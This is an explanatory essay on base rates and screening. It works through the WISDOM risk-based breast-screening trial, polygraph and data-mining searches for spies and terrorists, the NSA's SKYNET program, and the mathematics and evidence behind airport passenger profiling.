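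### The WISDOM trial

Screening guidelines depend mainly on age, although women of the same age can have very different risks. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, published by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in December 2025, reported the WISDOM trial (Women Informed to Screen Depending on Measures of Risk). The trial randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to either a mammogram every year or a schedule based on their own risk.

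The researchers estimated the chance that each woman in the risk-based group would develop breast cancer within five years. They began with a statistical model that uses age, race and ethnicity, breast density, past biopsies and family history. They then looked for harmful variants in nine genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, and calculated a polygenic risk score, which combines the small effects of up to 126 common genetic variants.

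*Integrating breast cancer polygenic risk scores at scale in the WISDOM Study* (Fergus, Heise and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trial used Bayes' rule to combine the polygenic risk score with the model's estimate. An average score is about 1, and a score of 1.5 would raise a risk of 1% to about 1.5%. For a woman in her forties, that increase is enough to change the advice from no screening to screening. The scores changed the recommendation for 14% of women in their forties and 10% of older women, but had little effect on the total number of screens recommended.

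The four tiers were as follows. The last two columns give yearly rates per 100,000 women.

| Tier (share of women) | Who was in it | Schedule | Invasive cancers | Biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (2%) | Five-year risk of at least 6%, or a high-risk gene variant | Mammogram and MRI in turn, every six months | 1,279 | 6,647 |
| Elevated (8%) | Mainly the top 2.5% of risk for their age | Mammogram every year | 428 | 3,207 |
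| Average (63%) | Most women from 50, and women in their forties with a risk of at least 1.3% | Mammogram every two years | 233 | 1,173 |
| Lowest (27%) | Mainly women in their forties with a risk below 1.3% | None until age 50 or a risk of 1.3% | 169 | 981 |

Invasive cancer was more than seven times as common in the highest tier as in the lowest. If mammograms had the error rates that Li and colleagues found, a recalled woman would have about a 10% chance of invasive cancer in the highest tier and a 1.5% chance in the lowest. These figures are only a rough guide because of the spectrum effect. The risk model counts dense breasts as a risk factor, so women with high estimated risks are more likely to have mammograms that are hard to read.

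A high-risk gene variant put a woman in the highest tier whatever her other risk factors. Of the 10,884 randomised women who completed the genetic test, 79 had such a variant. Asking about relatives would have missed some of them, since 30% of WISDOM participants with a variant of this kind reported no family history.

Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues (2026) invert this figure in *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening*, writing that 30% of participants with no known family history had a harmful variant. That is impossible, because almost half of the women had no known family history and only about 3% of those tested had a harmful variant of any kind. Closer to 0.5% of women without a family history carry a high-risk variant.

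Over a median of 5.1 years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group developed cancers of stage IIB or higher. (For example, a tumour of 2 to 5 cm that has spread to one to three lymph nodes is stage IIB.) The rates were 30.0 and 48.0 per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one woman followed for one year. The risk-based group's rate was 18.0 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.2 lower to 4.1 higher. Each group had about 260 cancers of all stages.

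The risk-based group had 8% fewer mammograms than the annual group. Women in the two lower risk tiers had more mammograms than the trial recommended, while women in the annual group often skipped theirs. Esserman and colleagues had also hoped for fewer biopsies, but the risk-based group had slightly more, at 1,371 per 100,000 person-years compared with 1,272 in the annual group. The confidence interval for this difference ran from 17.9 fewer to 215.3 more. The risk-based group also had about 50% more MRI scans.

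### What non-inferiority shows

Esserman and colleagues designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, which means showing that a new approach is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 50 extra cancers of stage IIB or higher per 100,000 person-years, or one for every 2,000 women screened for a year. This margin was generous, since the annual group's entire rate was 48 and a schedule that doubled it would still have fallen within the margin. The result was much better than the test required, because the confidence interval makes an increase of more than about four per 100,000 person-years unlikely.

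The interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that risk-based screening reduces advanced cancer. Fernandez (2025) overstated the result in the university's announcement, *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, by writing that the approach can reduce it. The announcement also quoted Esserman saying the findings "should transform clinical guidelines".

The main weakness is that the two groups had similar screening. Depending on the tier and the year, between 45% and 60% of women followed their recommended schedule at first, and only 20% to 30% did so later. As a result, the risk-based group had 4.3 mammograms per ten person-years and the annual group had 4.7, when it was supposed to have about ten. Poor adherence makes it harder for a trial to show a difference, but it can make non-inferiority easier to show, because two groups that behave alike will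 tend to have similar results. Nancy Baxter and Kelly Anne Phillips made a similar point in an editorial quoted in medwireNews' *Risk-based breast cancer screening noninferior to annual mammograms*, accepting that the trial increases confidence in the safety of risk-based screening but saying that its effectiveness "remains uncertain".

The trial did not measure deaths either. Advanced cancer is a reasonable early sign of mortality, since survival is worse at later stages, but it cannot replace a count of deaths, so Ebell (2026), in *Risk-Based Mammography Is Noninferior to Annual Screening*, calls for longer follow-up. He also points out that most women in the risk-based group received the same advice, a mammogram every two years from age 50, which is close to what many guidelines already recommend for everyone. WISDOM had no group in which all women followed that simpler schedule, so it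 cannot show how much the genetic tests and risk estimates added.

The Society of Breast Imaging, which recommends yearly mammograms from the age of 40, rejected the trial's conclusions. Some of its objections are reasonable. The extra MRI scans might explain the lower number of advanced cancers, and 85% of the women had had a mammogram in the two years before they joined, which would already have found some tumours. But the society wrongly claimed that the trial recorded only cancers of stage IIB or higher. The American College of Radiology made the same mistake, according to AuntMinnie's *Study highlights risk-based breast cancer screening; ACR responds*. MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, will report in 2027.

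### When the average benefit misleads

Subgroups can also differ in how much they gain or lose from the same test. In Li and colleagues' study, three-dimensional mammography reduced recalls from 10.1% to 8.6% of examinations overall. Recalls clearly fell among women with one affected mother, sister or daughter. The overall recall figure does not show the trade-off for women with only more distant affected relatives. Their fall in recalls could have been due to chance, while biopsies rose from 1.3% to 1.7% of examinations. The extra biopsies may still have been worthwhile, because the newer method may also have found about one more cancer per 1,000 examinations in this group.

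Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that an average can favour the wrong policy even when the groups have the same disease rate. Their argument concerns medical prediction models in general, which researchers often judge by "net benefit", the share of people correctly treated minus a penalty for those treated unnecessarily. The penalty depends on the harm of unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of necessary treatment.

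Their example has two groups of 100,000 people, and half of each group has the disease. Treating a sick person adds 60 points of quality of life in group 1 and 45 in group 2. Treating a healthy person takes away 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 2. The benefit is 15 times the harm in both groups, so both have the same treatment threshold, a 6.25% chance of disease. The question is whether doctors should use a model to decide whom to treat or simply treat everyone.

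| Using the model instead of treating everyone | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people left untreated | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Healthy people spared treatment | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Change in quality-of-life points | −104,000 | +102,000 |

Across both groups, the model loses 2,000 points, so treating everyone is better. Net benefit leads to the opposite conclusion because it counts sparing 15 healthy people as equal to treating one sick person, which makes the 49,000 spared worth about 3,267 sick people treated. The model then loses 1,733 in group 1 and gains 2,267 in group 2, so it appears better by about 533. The mistake is to add these figures as though treating a sick person were worth the same in both groups. The best policy is to treat everyone in group 1 and use the model in group 2, but this cannot be seen from either average.

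The example proves that the reversal is possible, but not that it is common. Wang and colleagues also tested their argument on SCORE2, a model that predicts heart disease. Net benefit favoured treating all men but using the model to decide which women to treat, while the average across both sexes favoured using the model for everyone. The average gave the right answer, because the best available estimates put treatment at 1.87 times as effective in men as in women, and the ratio would have had to exceed 2.16 to reverse the overall conclusion. They add that recalibrating the model, so that its predicted risks match the observed ones, should remove the conflict between the results for men and women.

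WISDOM's main result is also an average. A decrease in advanced cancers among women who had extra scans could hide a small increase among women in their forties who went without mammograms. The trial's graphs cannot rule this out, because they compare each tier with the whole annual group rather than with women in it at similar risk.

### The limits of tailoring

A schedule based on individual risk can only be as good as its risk estimates. Genetic scores tend to predict less well for people whose ancestry is poorly represented in the studies used to build the scores. The WISDOM researchers tried to correct this by building separate scores for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women. Fergus and colleagues found that the scores probably still underestimated risk slightly for Asian, Black and Hispanic participants. An underestimate matters most for a woman in her forties whose true risk is just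 above 1.3%, because if her estimate fell below that threshold, the trial would have advised her not to have mammograms yet.

There was too little genetic data to build separate scores for Native American women and for those who reported mixed, other or no race, so the researchers used the figures for White women. This affected about 4% of the participants with a score. The researchers also adjusted the scores so that the average was close to 1 in each of the four main groups. This prevents scores from being too high or too low for a whole group, but it does not ensure that they distinguish higher-risk women from others equally well in every group.

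About a quarter of the women in the risk-based group never completed the genetic test, usually because they did not return the kit. Fergus and colleagues found that the women left out of their analysis, who had no score or only an earlier version of it, were younger and less likely to be White than the women included.

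## Searching whole populations for spies and terrorists

Breast screening is workable partly because about one woman in 100 has cancer and a biopsy can usually show whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has it. Spies and terrorists are much rarer, and the security agencies that screen for them have no equivalent of a biopsy.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other physical responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using it to screen staff, particularly at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. It imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and gives the expected results at two thresholds for failing the test:

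| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, the test flags 1,606 people for investigation, including eight of the ten spies. At the second, it flags only 41 people but misses eight spies. The test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly at the second threshold, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9% of them.

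These figures are for a test more accurate than the polygraph. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. (Guessing would score 0.50.) The council thought it highly unlikely that real screening could reach this level. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four imitated employee screening.

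The council concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph for screening. If they used it, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against an employee. It accepted that screening might deter spies and prompt confessions, but those benefits come from people's belief in the test, whether or not it works. The Department of Energy later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

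### Why a failed test means more for a suspect

The National Research Council repeats the exercise for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the threshold that catches 80% of liars, 4,800 suspects fail, and 4,000 of them (83%) are guilty, compared with 0.5% of the employees who failed.

The test fails 80% of liars and 16% of truthful people in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate.

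The National Research Council calls the number of false alarms for each correct alarm the false positive index. It found that the base rate affects this index far more than either the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold. With the same test and threshold, the index is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are.

Screening also has to use more general questions. An investigator can ask a suspect "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both know what would count as a truthful answer. A screening question might be whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. People may be unsure what counts, and may feel they are lying when they are not. The test is therefore probably less accurate in screening, which adds to the base-rate problem.

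The council's tables use the same error rates for everyone, so they leave out some variation that the council describes in its text. Truthful people may respond as liars do if the examiner believes they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. If so, innocent suspects will fail more often than innocent employees, and 83% is too high. Spies may also be trained to beat the test, in which case the average sensitivity overstates the chance of catching them. This is the spectrum effect again, with the added difficulty that spies, unlike diseases, can deliberately try to avoid detection.

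### Leak hunts in 2025 and 2026

US agencies now use the polygraph to look for employees who talk to journalists. The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it had begun doing this, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense were doing it too, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff at the Pentagon, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026), which was based on a New York Times story. The leaks included information about a munitions shortage caused by the war with Iran. Some of the country's highest-ranking military officials took the tests in that investigation, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

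The base rate in such a group is uncertain, but it is probably much higher than in the table of spies. The council thought that unauthorised disclosure, including "pillow talk", was far more common than espionage, and investigators of a known leak can concentrate on people who had the information. Suppose that one of the 50 was a leaker and that the test had the error rates from the council's first threshold. About nine people would fail, each with roughly a 9% chance of being the leaker. If there were five leakers, the chance would be 36%. Either figure could justify a closer look at someone's phone records, but in both cases most of those who failed would be innocent.

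The council found that, for specific incidents and people with no training in countermeasures, the polygraph could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". A former CIA officer gave a harsher account in Defense One (2025), claiming that the National Academy of Sciences, the council's parent body, had found the test to rest more on theatre than on fact. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, is wary of the certainty that the tests can appear to convey. His milder complaint fits the evidence better.

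The Pentagon has also worked on AI tools that estimate trustworthiness from a person's words, voice and face. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that officials now say some of this technology is not part of their current overhaul of polygraph interviews. Better accuracy would help, but if one employee in 1,000 were a spy, even a tool with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would mostly flag innocent people.

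### The argument against mining everyone's data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government considered looking for terrorists by searching records of calls, purchases and travel for suspicious patterns, a use of data mining. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued that this could not work. Schneier (2005), in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, imagines a system that examines a trillion events a year, or about ten a day for each person in the United States. Ten of the events are real terrorist plots. The system misses only one plot in 1,000 and raises a false alarm for only one innocent event in 100. (The essay carries the date March 2005, but it refers to a news report from February 2006.)

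One per cent of a trillion is 10 billion, so there are a billion false alarms for every real plot. The police would have to investigate 27 million alarms a day to find about one plot a month. If the false-positive rate fell to one in a million, they would still have about 2,750 false alarms a day, and the stricter system would miss more plots.

Schneier contrasts this with credit card fraud, where data mining works well. About 1% of American cards were stolen and misused each year, thieves tend to buy similar things, and a false alarm requires only a phone call from the company. Terrorist plots are rare and differ from one another, and a false alarm can use up days of an investigator's time.

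He counts events rather than people, which makes the result look worse than it needs to. Ten billion false alarms would be more than 30 a year for every American. No agency would investigate each one separately, and any sensible system would first group the alarms by person. A real plot would also involve many events, which together would be stronger evidence than a single event.

The psychologist Floyd Rudmin counted people instead. Schneier, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, reprinted the calculation in July 2006. Rudmin assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans and considered three versions of a surveillance system:

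| Terrorists identified | Innocent people flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a terrorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.3% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 3,000 | 23% |

Rudmin called all three useless, because even 23% is well below the 50% of a coin toss.

Jonas and Harper (2006) make a different argument in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, starting from what the government already knew before the September 11 attacks. The CIA knew that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card with one another. But the FBI assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, less than three weeks before the attacks, and treated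 it as routine.

Jonas and Harper therefore support starting with a suspect and following that person's connections, but oppose searching everybody's data for patterns. Their example of the first approach combines three facts that would mean little alone: an informant reports that a man visited Afghanistan in June 2001, business records show that he later trained as a scuba diver, and a captured computer contains al-Qaeda's plans to use divers to mine cruise ships.

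Starting with a suspect replaces the general population with a much smaller reference class that has a much higher base rate, as in the council's comparison of suspects and employees. However, this approach cannot find plotters with no known connection to a suspect. Jonas and Harper also had the benefit of hindsight, as they acknowledge, because they knew which two names to follow out of all those the agencies had at the time.

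### SKYNET

The best-known example of such a search is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) project that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and movements resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about it from the documents Edward Snowden leaked.

The slides describe records from about 55 million phones and only seven known couriers. Analysts trained the program on six couriers, tested whether it could pick out the seventh, and repeated this with each courier held out in turn. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18%, or 0.008% for a version with more training examples. Applied to all 55 million phones, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. If there were 100 couriers in the country, only about one in 90 phones flagged by even the better version would belong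 to a courier. A miss rate estimated from seven people is also very uncertain.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but he denied belonging to either. A journalist who interviews militants travels to the same places and calls some of the same people as a courier.

A 2016 Ars Technica article went much further, suggesting that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. The slides do not show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. They describe tests of a method, and do not reveal how many of the flagged phones analysts examined or what other evidence they required. They also report how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, which suggests that analysts meant to work down a ranked list.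 The figure of thousands depends on the agency treating every phone above the threshold as a target.

### If a flag is only the first step

Readers of Schneier's blog objected in the same way to Rudmin's calculation, pointing out that the coin toss is the wrong comparison. A group chosen by coin toss would contain one terrorist per 300,000 people, the same proportion as in the population. In a group where 1.3% are terrorists, the proportion is about 4,000 times higher, and investigators could narrow the group down further.

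One reader, Mike Hamburg, described how they might do it, using invented numbers. About 30 analysts review the 30,000 cases and reduce them to 3,000, including perhaps 100 terrorists. A closer review leaves 300 or 400 people, 50 of them terrorists. A chance of about one in seven would be a good reason for the police to investigate. But the process finds only 50 of Rudmin's 1,000 terrorists, because each stage misses some.

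As with repeated medical tests, further checks help only to the extent that their errors are independent of the first system's. Suppose a second test detects half of all terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. Rudmin's first version flags 400 terrorists and 30,000 innocent people. If the errors are independent, the second test leaves 200 terrorists and 300 innocent people, and the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist rises from 1.3% to 40%. But the first system may have flagged most of the innocent people because they often call relatives in a war zone. If the second test reacts to the same calls and flags half of the 30,000 innocent people, 200 terrorists and 15,000 innocent people remain, and the chance is still 1.3%.

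The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other tests in this way but found no serious studies of the idea. It also noted that doctors who screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test usually have a more accurate test to use next, but polygraph examiners have no such test.

Another reader, Tamas, objected that no one can judge whether a system is useful from a probability alone, without estimating the harms involved. Under the threshold rule that doctors use, acting on a 1.3% chance is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a terrorist is more than about 75 times the harm to an innocent person. Spending a few minutes reading a file would easily meet this standard. But Rudmin had in mind people whom the authorities would investigate, detain and interrogate, which would do far more harm to the 30,000 innocent people among them.

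Chatham House (2019) adds that accurate prediction could mean fewer people face intrusive monitoring, by directing attention to those most likely to pose a threat. This argument is fair if the alternative is to watch more people closely, but weaker if the alternative is to follow known suspects, since a system that scores everyone needs data about everyone.

These replies show that Rudmin had not proved mass searches useless, but they don't show that any actual search was useful. Schneier cites a New York Times report that the NSA's eavesdropping program had produced thousands of tips a month, and writes that every one was a false alarm. If that is right, it is stronger evidence against the program than either hypothetical calculation. In *NRC Report*, Tunkelang quotes a later National Research Council report, which concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible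 as an objective nor desirable". Tunkelang replied that every method produces false positives, so much of the question is whether data mining does better than the alternatives.

### Some innocent people match more often

Rudmin's calculation also applies the same 0.01% false-positive rate to every innocent person. Suppose instead that 3 million people with frequent foreign contacts receive half of the 30,000 false alarms. Their false-positive rate is then 0.5%, while everyone else's is about 0.005%. If half of the terrorists the system identifies also belong to this group, a flag has the same 1.3% chance of being correct in both groups. Innocent people in the first group would be about 100 times as likely to be flagged, but this difference would not show in either the overall false-positive rate or the predictive value.

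Differences this large can arise from fairly small differences in the data. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as having been near the scene of a crime. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

This seems a strict requirement. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 3 in 10³⁵. But any 15 will do, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person has five matches on average, and the number varies around that average approximately according to the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events:

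chance of exactly j matches = e⁻⁵ × 5ʲ ÷ j!

Adding up the chances for 15 matches or more gives 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts per million innocent people.

Pollanen then compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent residents, in a smaller system with 100 attributes and a threshold of three matches. The chance of matching each attribute is 0.5% in neighbourhood A and 2% in B, perhaps because the authorities collect more data in B. Residents of A average 0.5 matches, and about 1,400 of them reach the threshold. Residents of B average two, and about 32,300 reach it. A fourfold difference in the chance of each match therefore produces a 23-fold difference in false alerts. The overall false-positive rate is about 17%, compared with 1.4% in A and 32% in B, so an official who used it for both neighbourhoods would make the pooling error.

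The gap grows because a threshold well above the average catches only unusual people in A but quite ordinary people in B. Raising the threshold to four matches reduces false alerts to about 175 in A and 14,300 in B, but increases the ratio between them to more than 80. With the same fourfold difference, the larger system, which has 1,000 attributes and a threshold of 15, would flag about 90% of innocent people in B, roughly 4,000 times the rate in A.

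### Is failure inevitable?

Pollanen concludes that, beyond a certain scale, no change of threshold or algorithm can prevent failure, and that bias is mathematically inevitable when some groups are watched more closely than others. Both conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

One assumption is that a person's matches are independent. But someone who was near one crime scene is more likely to have been near another in the same street. Pollanen accepts this and estimates the effect only roughly, but it can be very large. Suppose that the 1,000 attributes come in 100 sets of ten, and that anyone who matches one attribute in a set matches all ten. The average is still five matches per person, but matching two sets is now enough to flag someone, and false alerts rise from 226 to about 90,000 per million people.

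The model also treats different people's matches as independent. They might instead be positively related, for instance because many people attended the same event. If each person's chance of a flag stayed the same, the expected number of false alerts would still be 226 per million, but the alerts would come in clusters and the chance of having none would be higher. Under that condition, Pollanen is wrong to write that false alerts would be more common than the model predicts.

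A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out terrorists. It describes how often innocent people reach the threshold, but the value of a flag also depends on how often real targets reach it. Suppose there are 100 targets among a million people, as in the opening example. If targets have an average of ten matches, a threshold of 15 finds about eight of them, along with the 226 innocent people. If they have an average of 25 matches, a threshold of 20 finds about 87 of them and will probably flag no innocent people. The same system could therefore be nearly useless or extremely good. Pollanen did not test the model on real surveillance data, which are usually secret.

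The second of those cases also shows how much the threshold matters. Raising it from 15 to 20 matches reduces false alerts from 226 per million to about one per three million. Pollanen's argument that such systems will eventually fail depends on the amount of data growing exponentially while the threshold stays fixed. In one example, a border system begins with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of a match, and flags anyone with five matches. If the number of attributes grows by 50% a year, innocent travellers will average five matches after about four years, and the system will flag more than half of them. But an agency would presumably notice this and raise the threshold.

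Pollanen replies that raising the threshold in proportion to the data would work only if the monitored population also grew enormously. This misreads the model's formula, which gives the largest population that a system can screen reliably, so a smaller population is no problem. If the system with 1,000 attributes grew to 2,000 and its threshold doubled to 30, false alerts would fall to about one per four million people, as long as the matches remained independent. Pollanen also acknowledges that a system whose data stop growing may never reach the point of failure.

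For most of Pollanen's paper, a system fails if it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. By that standard every large screening programme fails, including mammography. A better test, used in the paper's section on Bayes' rule, is whether false alerts greatly outnumber correct ones. That section gives DNA as an example of a search that can succeed. A full profile matches an unrelated person with a probability of about one in a trillion, so a search of a million people will almost never produce a chance match. Looking for one person in a million is feasible if the evidence is specific enough, but patterns of calls and journeys have not been shown to be that specific.

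The conclusion about bias is stronger. If two groups have different chances of matching and the system applies the same threshold to both, their false-positive rates must differ. Separate thresholds could remove most of the difference. For example, requiring six matches in B and three in A would produce about 1,700 false alerts in B and 1,400 in A. Pollanen objects that this merely builds the unequal surveillance into the rules, and that the remedy is to collect data equally. That is an argument about fairness, which the mathematics does not settle. The higher threshold in B might also miss more of the real offenders there, unless offenders in B also have more matches than offenders in A.

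## Airport checks: what to do when risks are unequal

Airport staff can search only some passengers thoroughly, and passengers differ in risk. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press proved that, under certain conditions, the obvious policy of searching people in proportion to their risk finds an offender no faster, on average, than picking people with no regard to risk. This holds even if staff have good estimates of each passenger's risk and search someone ten times as likely to be dangerous with ten times the probability.

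### The square-root rule

Press imagines a population of N people that contains exactly one offender. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the offender, and let qᵢ be the chance that any one check falls on that person. Nobody records who has already passed, so each check is a fresh draw from the whole population. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a four with a die. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives

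average number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

If staff pick everyone with equal probability, each q is 1/N and the sum is N, because the probabilities p add up to 1. If they pick people in proportion to risk, each q equals the matching p, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. Under proportional picking, staff keep checking the same innocent high-risk people, which wastes as much effort on average as the risk estimates save.

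The best rule lies between checking everyone equally and checking people in proportion to their risk. If pᵢ is person i's risk and qᵢ is their chance of being checked, moving a little checking from person j to person i shortens the average search whenever pᵢ/qᵢ² is larger than pⱼ/qⱼ². The average search is therefore shortest when p/q² is the same for everybody, so each person's chance of a check is proportional to the square root of their risk. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone with nine times the risk should be checked three times as often.

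Suppose there are 100 people, with a 90% chance that the offender is among ten of them, or 9% for each, and a 10% chance that the offender is among the other 90, or about 0.11% for each. The square roots of these individual probabilities are 0.3 and 0.033. They add up to 3 in each group, so the two groups should get equal numbers of checks.

| How staff pick people | High-risk group's share of checks | Average checks if the offender is high-risk | Average checks if the offender is low-risk | Overall average |
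|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| By square root of risk | 50% | 20 | 180 | 36 |
| In proportion to risk | 90% | 11 | 900 | 100 |

Equal and proportional picking differ much more than their overall averages suggest. Within the first 20 checks, proportional picking finds the offender 77% of the time, the square-root rule 59% and equal picking 18%. Proportional picking has a poor average because, one time in ten, the offender is in the low-risk group and the search takes about 900 checks. Someone who cared mainly about a quick result would still prefer proportional picking to the square-root rule.

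Press's proof therefore gives little support to UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), which reported his view that racial profiling does no better than uniform random sampling. He showed this for only one form of profiling and one measure of success, and his own solution was a weaker form of profiling. Schneier's *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* passed on a summary of the proof, and several readers made the same complaint about its headline.

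### If the screener has a memory

In *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) set out the assumptions behind the rule and examined what happens without them. The most important assumption is that screeners do not remember earlier checks. If they never check the same person twice, equal picking in the example needs 50.5 checks on average, the square-root rule 18.5 and proportional picking 11.5. Proportional picking is then the best of the three because it no longer wastes checks on people who have already passed.

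Checking people in order from highest risk to lowest takes even fewer checks, at 10.5. Press called this the authoritarian strategy, since a government would have to list its citizens and screen them in order. But Hoogstrate and Klaassen point out that if the authorities knew a wanted criminal was on a particular flight, the airline could do something similar by calling passengers one by one at the gate.

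The risk estimates also have to be right. If the ten supposedly high-risk people are no more dangerous than anyone else, equal picking still takes 100 checks on average, but the square-root rule takes 164 and proportional picking takes 811. Proportional picking does worse than equal picking whenever the high-risk group's true share of the probability is below the estimated 90%, but the square-root rule does better than equal picking as long as that share is above 50%.

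Two other results are counterintuitive. If checks can miss an offender, people who are harder to detect should be checked more often. Suppose two people are equally risky, but a check would always expose one and would expose the other only a quarter of the time. Staff should check the second person twice as often. Frequent flyers should have a smaller chance of being searched on each trip, because they pass through checkpoints more often. Someone who flies ten times as often as another passenger of equal risk should have a tenth of the chance per trip.

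The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes there is an offender to find. On almost every day at almost every airport, no passenger is an attacker, so an airport cannot use a rule for finding an attacker quickly to decide how many searches are worth making.

### One chance to stop an attack

Press justified leaving out memory by noting that a terrorist passes through many checkpoints. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replied that this misunderstands the purpose of the checks, because a bomber who gets through does not come back to be screened again. On Meng's view, the checks should minimise the probability that the attacker escapes at a single checkpoint, which means searching the people with the highest risks until there is no capacity left.

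In Meng's example, 880 passengers include one attacker, and staff can search 220 of them. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 0.25% chance and the other 640 each have a chance of about 0.016%. The attacker escapes 75% of the time if every passenger is equally likely to be searched, 34% of the time under the square-root rule and 15% of the time if staff search the highest-risk passengers first.

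This is a decisive objection to using Press's proof against profiling at airports. His model better fits a search in which the offender keeps reappearing, such as police looking for a getaway car. Meng also found that if screeners had a great many chances instead of one, the rule that minimises the probability of escape would be close to checking everyone equally.

But if passengers can work out how the ranking operates, searching the highest risks first lets 660 of the 880 know that nobody will search them. Meng warned against treating his result as an argument for strong profiling, since terrorists may learn to exploit any rule that treats people unequally.

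### Looking for nervous passengers

All these calculations start with a risk estimate for each person. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs checkpoints at American airports, tried to estimate this risk from passengers' behaviour through a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Officers watched the queue, typically for less than 30 seconds per passenger, and gave people points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Anyone with enough points had a pat-down, a bag search and an informal interview. If the person gathered more points during the interview, or if officers found something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

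In *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little evidence that this worked. It reported that the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT since 2007 and had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. GAO looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. In these, people who judged by behaviour alone were right at most 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If that accuracy applied equally to liars and truthful people, looking suspicious would multiply the odds of deception by only 1.17, which would justify about 8% more checks under the square-root rule.

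A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security was more favourable to SPOT. It compared about 23,000 passengers officers picked using SPOT with about 72,000 they picked at random, and found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. However, passengers counted as "high-risk" if they had forged documents or seriously prohibited items, or if the police arrested them. Most of the arrests in the SPOT group were for things like outstanding warrants, drunkenness and disorderly conduct, so SPOT may still be no good at finding people with bombs.

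The comparison was also unfair. Officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have examined them less carefully. Passengers in the SPOT group started the interview with the points that got them picked, while those in the random group started with few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so passengers in the SPOT group were more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to be arrested.

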